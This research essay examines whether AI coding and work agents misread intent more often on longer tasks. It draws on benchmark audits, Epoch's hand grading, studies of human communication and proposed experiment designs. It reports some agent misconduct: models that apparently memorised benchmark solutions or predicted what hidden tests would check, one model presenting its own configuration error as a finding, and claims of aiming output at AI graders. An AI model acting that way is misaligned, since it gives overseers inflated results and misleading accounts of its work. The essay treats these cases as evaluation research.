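OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description didn't mention, and another 5.1% of tasks had other faults. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that a strong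 model had trouble with. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of all 500.

One of the 82 concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. A user filed an issue complaining that it ignored type hints, which are notes in the code giving the kind of value a variable holds. For a variable `a` marked as text, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The project's own fix happened to add a helper function, `get_annotation`, and the benchmark's test file imports that function by name at the top, although the issue never mentions it.

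An agent could add the same ability inside an existing function, or in a new one with another name, and the diagram would show the type as requested. But the test file would then fail to import `get_annotation`, and the benchmark would record a failure. In the scores this looks just like a misreading, since the request left a choice open and the agent chose differently from the reference solution. Unlike the developer who wanted page links and got infinite scroll, though, the user of pyreverse had no reason to care what the helper function was called.

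One task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, has tests that are too broad. The original change fixed three issues with the `nthroot_mod` function, and the tests cover all three, but the benchmark's description mentions only one, a missing root. According to OpenAI, models often fix that issue correctly but fail the tests for the other two. The maintainers wanted all three fixes, and the agent's work falls short of that because the description left out two of them.

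An agent that has already seen the answer can also pass such tests without understanding what the person wanted, which makes it appear excellent at interpreting vague requests. One Django task requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes and predicted that hidden tests would check for it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible, and every leading model the auditors probed could reproduce some of the benchmark's solutions or task descriptions.

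METR's check of 31 failed patches seems to conflict with the audit. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid solution on only one of them. In METR's sample, agents failed the tests in about 44% of attempts. If 16% of tasks were impossible to pass, those tasks would account for over a third of the failures. Maintainers who accept 68% of good patches should then have approved a failed patch on about seven of the 27 issues. Perhaps the agents' patches on flawed tasks usually had real faults too. METR also didn't choose the 31 patches at random, and the three examples above come from projects that its maintainers didn't cover.

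### SWE-Bench Pro and the question of longer tasks

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation and estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each one in its code repository, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers separately reviewed the same tasks. Access to the code helped the agents distinguish ordinary ambiguity, which a reader can often resolve by studying nearby files, from details that nobody could have worked out.

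Some defects make the test too hard and others make it too easy. Overly strict tests, descriptions with missing requirements and misleading descriptions can all fail good work. Low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature, let incomplete work pass. The best score on these tasks had reached 80.3%, which leaves 144 failures, fewer than the number of broken tasks. Some models must therefore have passed tasks whose defects should have stopped them:

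| Number of tasks | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 200 | 249 |
| Broken mainly because the tests check too little | 30 | 69 |
| Broken in other ways | 170 | 180 |
| Failed by the best-scoring model | 144 | 144 |
| Broken in other ways but passed (minimum) | 26 | 36 |

The model may have guessed the right names from the project's conventions or copied the solution, or the reviewers may have been too quick to call a task broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

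This also matters for LHAW and HiL-Bench, which borrowed tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Both kept only tasks that models could pass with complete information, which probably excluded most tasks with unfair tests. But this screening would not remove tasks whose solutions a model had memorised, and such a model might fill in deleted details from memory. This may partly explain why removing details hurt agents' performance less on SWE-Bench Pro than on LHAW's other sources.

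Longer tasks may well have more defects, because a larger change introduces more names, options and behaviours for a test to depend on. If each detail had a 2% chance of being tested but not stated, the chance of at least one defect would be about 10% for a task with five details and 45% for a task with 30. OpenAI points out that developers wrote the original issues for collaboration, often with long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. Large changes probably involve more discussion, so the issue that the agent reads may omit more of what the parties agreed.

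There is little evidence that defects increase with task length. Excluding low-coverage tests, which an audit of failed tasks would rarely find, 23–25% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are defective, compared with 16% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. *swe bench pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the full SWE-Bench Pro set, which found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests, some of which require exact class names. SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, does seem to have more defects, but the whole difference could be due to engineers having screened SWE-bench Verified for such problems in 2024, when they reviewed 1,699 tasks to select 500.

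Neither audit reports defects by task length. For SWE-bench Verified, researchers could compare the auditors' labels with the existing time estimates, but the way tasks were selected for the audit would bias the result. If o3 struggled more with long tasks, the auditors reviewed a larger share of them and would have found more of their defects, even if short tasks had just as many. A fair comparison needs a random sample of tasks at each length, including tasks that agents pass. Without one, defective tests could explain part of any rise in apparent misreading on longer benchmark tasks.

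### Current models on Epoch AI's own work

Human graders can accept any good solution and reject a bad one that happens to pass a test. The research organisation Epoch AI graded agents by hand on tasks from its own work, using the standards it applies to employees. A score is the share of items on a grading rubric that the output satisfies. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

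The October round had 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. A second round in November included their successors. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

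The reported weaknesses are mostly in judgement. On research tasks, the November models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that preference can't reliably correct itself by reviewing its work, even if it knows what the person asked for. However, two Claude models performed at the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

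Two failures from October show that low scores can have different causes. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment, set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. It made a plain error and failed to recognise it. Fable 5.1, asked to design a graphic and given many examples of Epoch's style, produced a chart crammed with too much information, while a human designer made a clean and simple one. The standard was implicit in the examples. Fable 5.1 may not have realised that the chart should be simple, or it may have understood this but lacked the skill to choose what to leave out.

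The difference between the two November leaders suggests that something besides general ability matters, possibly how well a model reads intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, argues that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's opinion, based partly on other users' reactions. Relative to Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra did better on automatically scored benchmarks than in Epoch's hand-graded test. Aiming at the grader could explain this, but so could poor taste in research.

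Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. These tasks differ in how much they leave to judgement, which may or may not be related to their length. Length could still matter by adding requirements, as it does by adding gaps in HiL-Bench. An agent with an independent 82% chance of meeting each requirement would meet every item on a ten-item rubric 14% of the time, and every item on a 30-item rubric only 0.3% of the time.

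## How well people carry out what other people meant

People misread each other too, so some of the failures blamed on agents may come from delegation in general. When army officers faced events that their orders had not foreseen, they did what their commander wanted in about a third of cases. But students who could talk freely while matching abstract shapes made mistakes only 2% of the time. Few such studies vary the length of the work, so they are better evidence of how length could increase misreading than of whether it does.

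### Orders that no longer fit the situation

Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, tested whether subordinates can tell what their commander would want once a plan breaks down. US Army orders include a statement of the commander's intent, which covers the operation's purpose, the method and the desired result. This statement is meant to guide subordinates when the rest of the order no longer applies.

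Four battalion commanders each received an order from the level above and wrote their own for four company commanders. Each company commander used the battalion order to write a company order, then briefed it back to the battalion commander. An investigator then read the orders and invented two events for each battalion. In one, something blocked the company's mission, but the company could still serve the battalion commander's larger purpose. In the other, the company succeeded unexpectedly and had to decide what to do next. The statement of intent contained enough information to deal with both events.

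The battalion commanders said what they would expect their subordinates to do. The company commanders thought aloud on video about the same events, and the battalion commanders watched the tapes and judged whether each decision matched their intent. That gave 32 decisions, and the success rate depends on how strictly one counts a match:

| What counts as a match | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any decision the battalion commander accepted | 17 of 32 | 53% |
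| The same, without matches by coincidence | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| The same, without decisions that really differed | 11 of 32 | 34% |

In the three coincidences, company commanders stayed where they were because they misinterpreted the information, and staying happened to be what the battalion commander wanted. In three other cases, the battalion commander accepted a substantially different decision because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". An agent benchmark that checks only the result would pass the first three cases, and a lenient human grader would pass the other three.

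With 32 decisions, the 95% confidence interval around 34% runs from about 20% to 52%, and it should be wider because the decisions came from only four battalions. The other 66% of decisions failed for different reasons, so that figure isn't a rate of misreading. Unsuccessful commanders generally didn't refer to the statement of intent, and some stuck to their assigned mission after events had made it pointless. But some got the tactics wrong, including one who ordered a move that the company had no time to complete, which looks more like a capability failure. Shattuck and Woods don't say how many decisions failed for each reason.

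The investigator also designed the events to make the written plan useless, so the 34% doesn't cover days when the plan works. But plans may fail often. Shattuck and Woods cite a field study of technicians using an expert system (a program that guides its user through a problem), in which the correct solution departed from the prepared procedure in 78% of cases.

A longer order doesn't necessarily help. The battalion commanders' statements often described the method in great detail. From such a statement, a subordinate can learn one way to reach the goal, but not which other outcomes would be acceptable if that way fails. A request to an agent can have the same weakness if it lists twenty steps without explaining their purpose.

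### Speakers who think they were understood

People can fix a request if they know it is unclear, but they are poor judges of their own clarity. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud while trying to convey one meaning. One example was "Angela shot the man with the gun", in which either Angela or the man could have the gun. The speakers then estimated whether the listener had understood.

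Schonwald's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, an account from the researchers' university, describes an experiment with 40 pairs of speakers and listeners and 16 ambiguous sentences. Listeners chose the wrong meaning 39% of the time. Speakers knew in advance that the sentences were ambiguous but still thought their intonation had made the meaning clear.

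Schonwald also reports that speakers were wrong in 46% of the cases where they thought they had succeeded. That is hard to reconcile with the overall failure rate of 39%, because speakers would have failed more often when they felt successful than when they didn't. The figure makes more sense as the share of misunderstandings that speakers didn't notice, which would be about 18% of all sentences. If speakers also wrongly suspected a misunderstanding in 12% of the other cases, they would have believed they had succeeded about 72% of the time, compared with a true rate of 61%.

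Listeners were as confident when they had the wrong meaning as when they had the right one, so asking them "is that clear?" would have revealed little. People who overheard the exchange and knew the intended meaning did not systematically overestimate the speaker's success. A colleague who knows what the requester wants may therefore be a better judge of whether a request is clear than the person who wrote it.

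These rates don't carry over to ordinary requests. The researchers chose sentences with two plausible meanings and supplied no context, whereas in conversation the context usually shows which meaning the speaker intended. HiL-Bench has the same limitation because its tasks include only gaps that an agent can't fill by guessing.

### What happens when people can talk back

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied eight pairs of students separated by a screen. Each student had the same 12 cards, showing abstract figures made from the pieces of a Chinese puzzle. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange a shuffled set in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked, and they repeated the task six times with new orders.

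| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's speaking turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 |
| Figures for which the matcher asked for more detail | 36% | 3% |

One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By round six, this had become "the ice skater". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs attribute the shortening to a process of presentation and acceptance, in which the speaker offers a description and the listener accepts it, asks for more or suggests a better one. The two move on only when both believe the listener has understood. Later descriptions can be short because they rely on what the pair already agreed on.

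So the length of a request doesn't reliably show how much it leaves open. "The ice skater" was a complete instruction for a partner who had been there from the start, but it might have puzzled a newcomer. Someone who has worked on a project for years may write to an agent in the same shorthand.

The pairs placed only 2% of figures wrongly, but every pair could talk, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done if they couldn't. *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004) included that comparison. A director told a builder, who couldn't see the originals, how to build ten Lego models of six to eight blocks each. In 28 pairs, the two could talk to each other. In another ten, the director recorded the instructions, and the builder worked from the recording later and could pause and rewind it freely.

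Builders who worked from recordings made many more errors than those who could talk with their director. Forgetting probably doesn't explain this, since anyone working from a recording could replay it. Pairs who could talk were much slower when the director couldn't see the builder's blocks. Directors who could see the blocks often changed what they were saying mid-sentence in response to what the builder was doing.

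The recorded instructions are the closest human parallel to a benchmark that gives an agent one message and nobody to ask. But Clark and Krych point out that professional writers are usually understood without immediate feedback, because they have learned to revise. A carefully edited task description should therefore be misunderstood less often than an improvised recording. All ten models also took roughly the same time to build, so the study can't show whether feedback matters more on longer tasks.

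### Two measured relations with size

In air traffic control, pilots repeat instructions back to the controller, which makes many mistakes visible and lets researchers directly measure how errors vary with the length of an instruction. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, analysed 51 hours of radio traffic from 2006 and counted the topics in each message, such as altitude, speed or a new radio frequency. Of 3,799 readbacks, 4.0% contained a wrong or transposed item. Messages with more topics produced more of these errors, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.14).

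Some of that correlation is inevitable, because a message with two topics has two things to get wrong. Pilots made 162 errors on 4,434 topics, or 3.7%. If that rate were the same for messages of every length, the correlation would be only about 0.08. The observed correlation is higher, which suggests that the error rate per topic also rose, from roughly 3% in messages with one topic to 5% in messages with two. The mix of topics could explain part of this rise. Pilots made mistakes on 6.1% of altimeter settings, compared with 2.6% of plain altitudes, and most altimeter settings came in messages that also covered something else.

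Prinzo's *The computation and effects of air traffic control message complexity* found that message length had an effect when aircraft were approaching an airport but not when they were departing.

Even where the effect is real, it is weak evidence about misread intent. Clark and Krych distinguish four stages of communication, in which the listener pays attention, identifies the words, understands what the speaker means by them, and considers responding. A readback mainly tests the first two. A pilot who repeats the wrong altitude has misheard or forgotten it, but it's possible to repeat the right one and still misunderstand the instruction. The result is more relevant to whether agents lose track of stated constraints when a request has many. The messages were also very short, and 84% of them covered a single topic.

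Research on software requirements covers much larger projects. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016) reports a survey of 228 organisations in ten countries, in which one respondent from each organisation picked the five most critical problems from a list of 21. Respondents picked incomplete or hidden requirements most often (48%). The table breaks down the answers by company size (small is up to 50 employees, large is over 250) and by method. Agile teams work in short cycles with frequent feedback, while plan-driven teams settle more of the requirements in advance.

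| Among the five most critical problems | Agile, small | Agile, large | Plan-driven, small | Plan-driven, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 60% | 44% | 64% | 47% |
| Requirements too abstract | 43% | 28% | 45% | 33% |
| Changing goals or requirements | 33% or less | 44% | 55% | 27% |
| Number of companies | 30 | 39 | 11 | 30 |

Larger companies were, if anything, less likely to choose incomplete or abstract requirements, but the groups are small enough for chance to explain the differences. A large company may also run small projects, so these figures can't show what happens as projects grow. Because each respondent could choose only five problems, the survey measures how a problem ranks against others. A large company could have more trouble with hidden requirements than a small one and still leave them out because five other problems were worse.

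Changing goals were a more common complaint in large agile companies than in small ones. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* suggests that large companies have longer projects, which give customers more time to change managers or involve new people. But among plan-driven companies, the complaint was more common in small ones, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

### Why longer work could leave more to misread

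The case for a link between misreading and task length rests mostly on argument. One argument is that longer tasks involve more situations that nobody foresaw, and each one, like a gap in a HiL-Bench task, is another chance to depart from what the person wanted. The risk depends on the number of such situations, though, and a long but routine task may contain none.

Larger projects also tend to have more people between the person who wants the result and the person who does the work. One respondent to the requirements survey described sales teams and product managers who "act as proxies for the end user". As an invented example, suppose a request has 20 details and each has a 95% chance of being passed on at each handover. On average, one detail is lost after the first handover and nearly three after the third. However, a go-between can also add information by asking the customer better questions.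 The officers' study can't show whether more handovers lead to more misunderstanding, because it tested only one step in the chain of command, although the Army's own manual required subordinates two levels down to understand the intent.

This mechanism depends on the number of handovers, not the hours of work. A long job involves handovers only if the agent divides it among other agents, as in some of Wang, Wen and colleagues' runs, where the managing agents garbled the task.

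What people want can also change during the work. One survey respondent complained of stakeholders who join late in a project and "come up with new things". A worker who delivers what the customer originally wanted hasn't misread the request, but a customer who has since changed their mind may still call it a misunderstanding.

Contracts suggest another reason, which is that writing everything down is expensive. A contract for a bathroom can cover nearly everything that matters, but a contract for a hospital would need clauses for thousands of unlikely problems, and writing them all would cost more than settling the few that arise. Larger projects would therefore leave more unstated. But they also put more money at stake, which justifies a more careful contract, so the number of unstated points per month of work could rise or fall. Developers may face the same trade-off when they write detailed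 instructions for large coding tasks.

Check-ins may not prevent a misreading, but they limit how long it lasts. If a worker misreads something at a random point in a 20-day job and nobody looks until the end, the mistake wastes ten days of work on average. If a check every five days reliably catches the mistake, the average falls to two and a half. Long work with frequent checks could therefore waste less effort than shorter work with none.

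The timing and form of the check matter. The company commanders briefed their orders back to the battalion commander before the unexpected events. This is a fairly demanding check, but it could show that they understood the plan while revealing little about what they would do if it no longer applied. Shattuck and Woods suggest testing a subordinate's understanding with hypothetical situations. Similarly, asking an agent "what will you do if the tests can't run?" may reveal more than asking it to summarize the request.

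### How far the comparison with agents holds

Officers and agents both have to apply instructions that somebody else wrote earlier, with a different situation in mind. HiL-Bench reproduces this problem with gaps that appear only during the work. Coding agents also make both kinds of error that Shattuck and Woods describe from studies of nuclear power plants, where operators kept following a rule after circumstances had changed or improvised without knowing enough to do it well.

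The comparison is weaker where people rely on a shared background. The officers had the same doctrine and training, and a new employee knows without being told that a company wouldn't want its customer database deleted. Agents have much of this general knowledge, but they usually don't know a particular team's history. METR's contractors didn't either, which probably helps explain why they were so much slower than maintainers on the same issues.

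Shared background can also make people overestimate how well they understand each other. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italians overestimated how well they had grasped a speaker's meaning, and did so more with Spanish than with a Chinese dialect, because the familiar language made them more confident. An agent that writes fluent English and knows the usual conventions may give its user similar false confidence, although the study didn't test that.

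People who work together can also learn each other's habits, as the students did with their ice skater. An agent that keeps no memory between sessions has to start this learning again each time. But time together isn't enough by itself. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those with longer service showed no clear advantage in matching their intent. The study included only 16 company commanders, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The commanders may also have had few chances to find out where they disagreed, whereas the students found out within seconds.

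The largest difference between people and agents is often the conditions they are tested under. An employee with a vague assignment can ask a question, show a draft or watch the manager's face. An agent in a benchmark usually gets one message, like the Lego builder working from a tape recording. We therefore can't conclude from its failures there that agents understand people less well than other people do.

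A fair comparison would give people and agents the same vague task, but none of the agent evaluations described above does this under equal conditions. METR's timed tasks came with complete instructions. Its review of code patches comes closer, but the human patches had already passed the projects' own review, while the agents had only one attempt. A useful human baseline would require skilled newcomers to start with the same message and files as the agent and have the same chance to ask questions.

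## Test designs that could separate misreading from inability

To find out whether misreading grows with task length, researchers need to vary task length and how much the request leaves out independently. None of the studies described so far varied both. HORIZON lengthened tasks whose instructions were already complete, while LHAW and HiL-Bench removed information without varying length. A combined test would need hundreds of tasks, and its answer could still depend on how the researchers measure the loss in performance.

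### Varying length and information separately

Suppose researchers write tasks of two or more lengths, chosen in advance and measured by human working time or the number of necessary steps. Agents attempt the tasks at each length L under three conditions. F(L) is the success rate with full information, U(L) is the rate with ordinary instructions and nobody to ask, and A(L) is the rate with ordinary instructions and a person who answers questions.

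The decline in F(L) measures how much harder the work gets, and F(L) − U(L) measures how much the missing details matter. F(L) − A(L) comes closer to measuring misread intent, because an agent that can ask can find out what the person wants.

Even with perfect data, the choice of scale can decide the answer. In this invented example, success falls with length under both conditions:

| Invented numbers | Short tasks | Long tasks |
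|---|---|---|
| Success with full information, F | 90% | 40% |
| Success with ordinary instructions, U | 70% | 25% |
| Gap, F − U | 20 points | 15 points |
| Proportion of success lost, (F − U)/F | 22% | 37.5% |
| Share of failures that full information would prevent, (F − U)/(1 − U) | 67% | 20% |

The gap shrinks with length, but the proportion of success lost grows. For measuring misreading, the proportion has the clearer meaning. If a run succeeds only when the agent reads the request correctly and can also do the work, and the two are independent, then

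U(L) = F(L) × (1 − m(L))

where m(L) is the chance of a misreading serious enough to fail the task. Solving for m gives 1 − U/F, which is the proportion of success lost. In the example, misreading therefore becomes more common on long tasks. The gap narrows only because many of the misread runs would have failed anyway. If the vaguest requests also describe the hardest work, the two are not independent and the estimate will be off.

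A rise in m could come from long requests having more gaps rather than from the agent reading them worse. If the short request has one gap and the long one has two, a 37.5% chance of misreading at least one gap in the long request works out to about 21% per gap (1 − √0.625), slightly less than the 22% on the short task. Researchers would therefore need two versions of each long request, one with as many gaps as people ordinarily leave and one with the same number as the short request. The gaps in the first version should come from real requests. Pu and colleagues based their four types of missing detail on cases where the omission had made agents fail or diverge, so gaps chosen that way would probably do more harm than typical ones.

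Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested the information half of this design on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. They rewrote the benchmark's instructions to make the success criteria explicit, without deleting anything. This raised the average success rate from 57.6% to 68.1% for GPT-5, from 70.2% to 73.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 50.8% to 55.5% for Kimi 2.5. But they took the clarifications from the scripts that grade the tasks, so some of the gain may come from telling agents about arbitrary details of the grading. In a test of misreading, the full-information instructions should state everything the person wanted, and the grading should check only that.

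### How many tasks the test would need

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for planning such a comparison. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n independent tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.5/√n when p is 50%. A change in the gap between two lengths combines four such rates (F and U at each length), so its standard error is √(4 × 0.25/n), or 1/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. For a change of 15 points,

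n = (2.8/0.15)² ≈ 350 tasks per cell

where a cell is one combination of length and condition. That makes 1,400 tasks in all.

Researchers can use fewer tasks if the same task appears in both conditions, or if agents attempt each task several times. Miller considers a case where success chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so a third of the variance in scores comes from differences between tasks and two thirds from luck in individual runs. The table applies that split to the gap, with a correlation of 0.5 between a task's chances of success in the two conditions.

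| Plan | Tasks per length | Tasks in total | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks in each condition, one run each | 700 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Different tasks in each condition, four runs each | 350 | 700 | 2,800 |
| Same tasks in both conditions, one run each | 290 | 580 | 1,160 |
| Same tasks in both conditions, four runs each | 116 | 232 | 1,856 |

Running the same tasks repeatedly in both conditions would reduce the total number of tasks to about the size of METR's whole suite. The condition in which the agent can ask a person questions would add runs but no tasks.

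A 15-point change is also large. In the invented example the gap changes by only 5 points, which would take about 2,300 independent tasks per cell to detect. Detecting the rise in the proportion lost would take about 830. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found in 60,000 runs that scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. In a study with one run per task, such noise could easily look like a 5-point change.

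These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If researchers derive several versions from one original task, an agent tends to pass or fail them together. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the naive one. Offsetting an error that much larger would require nine times as many tasks.

### Asking the agent to state its understanding

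Success rates show how often missing information matters, but not what the agent thought it was doing in a particular run. One way to find out is to have the agent write down what it thinks the person wants, what the finished result should look like and what it is assuming, both before its first action and at fixed points during the work. A grader who knows the person's real intention then marks each statement without seeing how the run ended.

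A statement that is wrong from the start suggests the agent misread the request. One that becomes wrong later suggests the agent lost track of the goal, or met a new gap and filled it badly. If every statement is right but the result is wrong, the likely cause is a capability failure or a broken constraint.

Writing the statement might change the agent's behaviour, but some evidence suggests it makes little difference. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, told agents to state their understanding of a bug and their strategy before editing any code. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with five runs each, success went from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5. These small changes make the statement more suitable for measuring understanding than for improving results. However, averages can hide changes that cancel out. When Mehta told GPT-5 to write a failing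 test first, its overall success barely moved, but it rose by 6 points on two of the five projects and fell by 10 on another. A safer method is to pause the run, put the questions to a copy of the agent and discard the copy.

The method can mistake a careless summary for a misreading, since an agent may leave a requirement out of its statement and still meet it. It can also miss real misreadings. If an agent writes "add pagination to the memes page", it has repeated the ambiguous word, so the grader can't tell whether it plans page links or infinite scroll. Concrete questions would work better, such as "what will the user click to see more memes?", but they may alert the agent to a gap it hadn't noticed, which is another reason to ask a copy of the agent.

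### Giving one request two possible intentions

Researchers could also write a vague request that fits two different intentions and randomly assign one intention to each run, with the agent seeing the same message either way. For the pagination request, half of the simulated developers would want page links and half would want infinite scroll. Researchers would check every finished page for both features and record whether the agent built the wanted one, the unwanted one or neither.

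An agent that builds the unwanted feature properly has shown that it can do substantial work, and the likely problem is that it picked the wrong task. But if the two features exclude each other and nothing in the project hints at the answer, no agent can choose correctly more than half the time. The test is therefore informative only if the agent can ask, or can find the answer somewhere. Suppose agents can ask, and the results are as follows:

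| Invented numbers | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Built the wanted feature | 70% | 30% |
| Built the unwanted feature | 10% | 10% |
| Built neither | 20% | 60% |
| Unwanted share of the working features | 12.5% | 25% |

Competent work on the wrong task is equally common at both lengths, but it accounts for twice the share of working features on long tasks as on short ones. Many of the 60% of agents that built neither the requested feature nor a different working one may have misread the request and then also failed at the work. Having agents state how they understood the request would help separate those runs from the ones where the agent understood it but couldn't do the work.

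*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses similar scoring for ambiguous questions. A model judge scores an answer from 0 to 10 against one specified interpretation. The judge could score the same answer once for each intention. But its instructions penalise omissions heavily, so an incomplete answer based on a correct reading may score about as badly as a partial misreading. Pass-or-fail checks on the feature itself would avoid that problem.

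The design can also mistake inability for misreading if one feature is harder to build. An agent might understand that the developer wants page links, fail to get them working and fall back on infinite scroll. Each intention therefore needs its own full-information runs. Agents can also avoid choosing between interpretations. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) trains models to list the possible interpretations of a question and answer each one, which is often helpful in a chat. But an agent that builds both features with a switch between them would pass both checks without knowing which one the developer wanted, so researchers need to decide beforehand whether that counts as success.

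### Correcting the agent partway through

If a misreading is the only thing wrong with a run, telling the agent what the person meant should fix it. To test this, researchers pause a run once the agent's statement or work shows a misreading, and copy it several times. One copy gets a correction, such as "I meant numbered page links". Another gets a neutral message, such as "please check your work and continue". A fresh agent also starts the task over with full information.

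If the corrected copy succeeds and the neutral one fails, the agent could do the work but misread the request. If the corrected copy fails but the fresh agent succeeds, the misreading may have done damage that the agent couldn't undo, or left it too little time to finish. If all of them fail, the agent probably can't do the task, whether or not it misread anything.

The neutral message matters because a second chance can help even if the agent learns nothing new about what the person wants. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared plain retries with retries that included a simulated user's feedback on what had gone wrong, allowing up to five of either kind.

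| Average success rate | Original | Plain retries | Retries with feedback | Share of the gain that plain retries also achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 64.5% | 73.0% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.2% | 77.4% | 42% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 62.3% | 72.7% | 53% |

Plain retries produced part of the improvement, so clearer instructions can't account for all of it. The rest can't all be credited to clarified intent either, because the simulated user saw the agent's actions and grading results, and its feedback could have pointed out an ordinary mistake. In a test of misreading, someone who hasn't seen the agent's errors should write the correction, and it should state only what the person wants.

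Neutral messages can also do harm. In a separate experiment, Mehta gave agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed, and all four models edited the correct code in 60–90% of runs. An agent that tends to treat any message as a reason to change something might spoil good work when told to check it. Sending the same messages to some runs without a misreading would show how often that happens.

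On longer tasks, a correction may also come later and leave more work to undo. If researchers always intervene halfway through, rescue rates could fall with task length because of the extra repair work. They could separate the effect of late correction from that of task length by varying when they correct the agent within tasks of the same length.

### Giving skilled people the same message

A final addition is a human baseline of skilled newcomers, tested at every task length under the same conditions as the agents. They state their understanding of the request at the same points as the agents do, so a grader can separate their misreadings from their other failures. If they also misread long requests more often, those requests probably leave out more information, and a rise in the agents' misreadings is weak evidence of a problem specific to agents.

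Mehta's results show why this is useful. In one task from Astropy, an astronomy library, the project's fix removed an automatic conversion of certain tables of data. In all five of its runs, Claude took the task to be adding a warning while keeping the old behaviour, and it spent 30 to 50 steps on each run. GPT-5 made the same choice in all five of its runs, in about 7 steps. Mehta counts this as a misinterpretation, but libraries often warn users before changing a behaviour, and some human developers might have done the same.

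Every model failed the same eight of Mehta's 50 tasks in every run. Mehta calls these tasks traps because the obvious reading of the issue leads away from the real fix. They make up 16% of the set, about the share of SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's audit found to be seriously flawed, but nobody has reported whether Mehta's eight are among the tasks the audit flagged. If several skilled people made the same mistakes on these eight, the fault would more likely lie in the issue or the tests than in the models.

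Researchers using a human baseline can mistake inexperience or low effort for evidence that a request is unclear. The baseline can also make agents look worse than they are if the people know things about the organisation that the agents don't. The main obstacle is time, since three people on each of 100 eight-hour tasks would need 2,400 hours. Researchers could save most of that time by asking people to read the request, look through the files for half an hour and write down their understanding and their questions, but this would miss gaps that appear only later in the work.

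### *The Hot Mess of AI*

Another approach is to repeat runs and check whether the failures are consistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, January 2026), presented at ICLR, is the large study closest to the question of how the kind of failure changes with length. It tested whether AI models fail more or less consistently as they reason and act for longer. The researchers were interested in safety, because a model that reliably pursues the wrong goal is dangerous in a different way from one that behaves erratically.

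They split a model's error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average behaviour, and variance is the spread of individual runs around that average. Their main measure is error-incoherence, the share of all error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes hardly ever recur.

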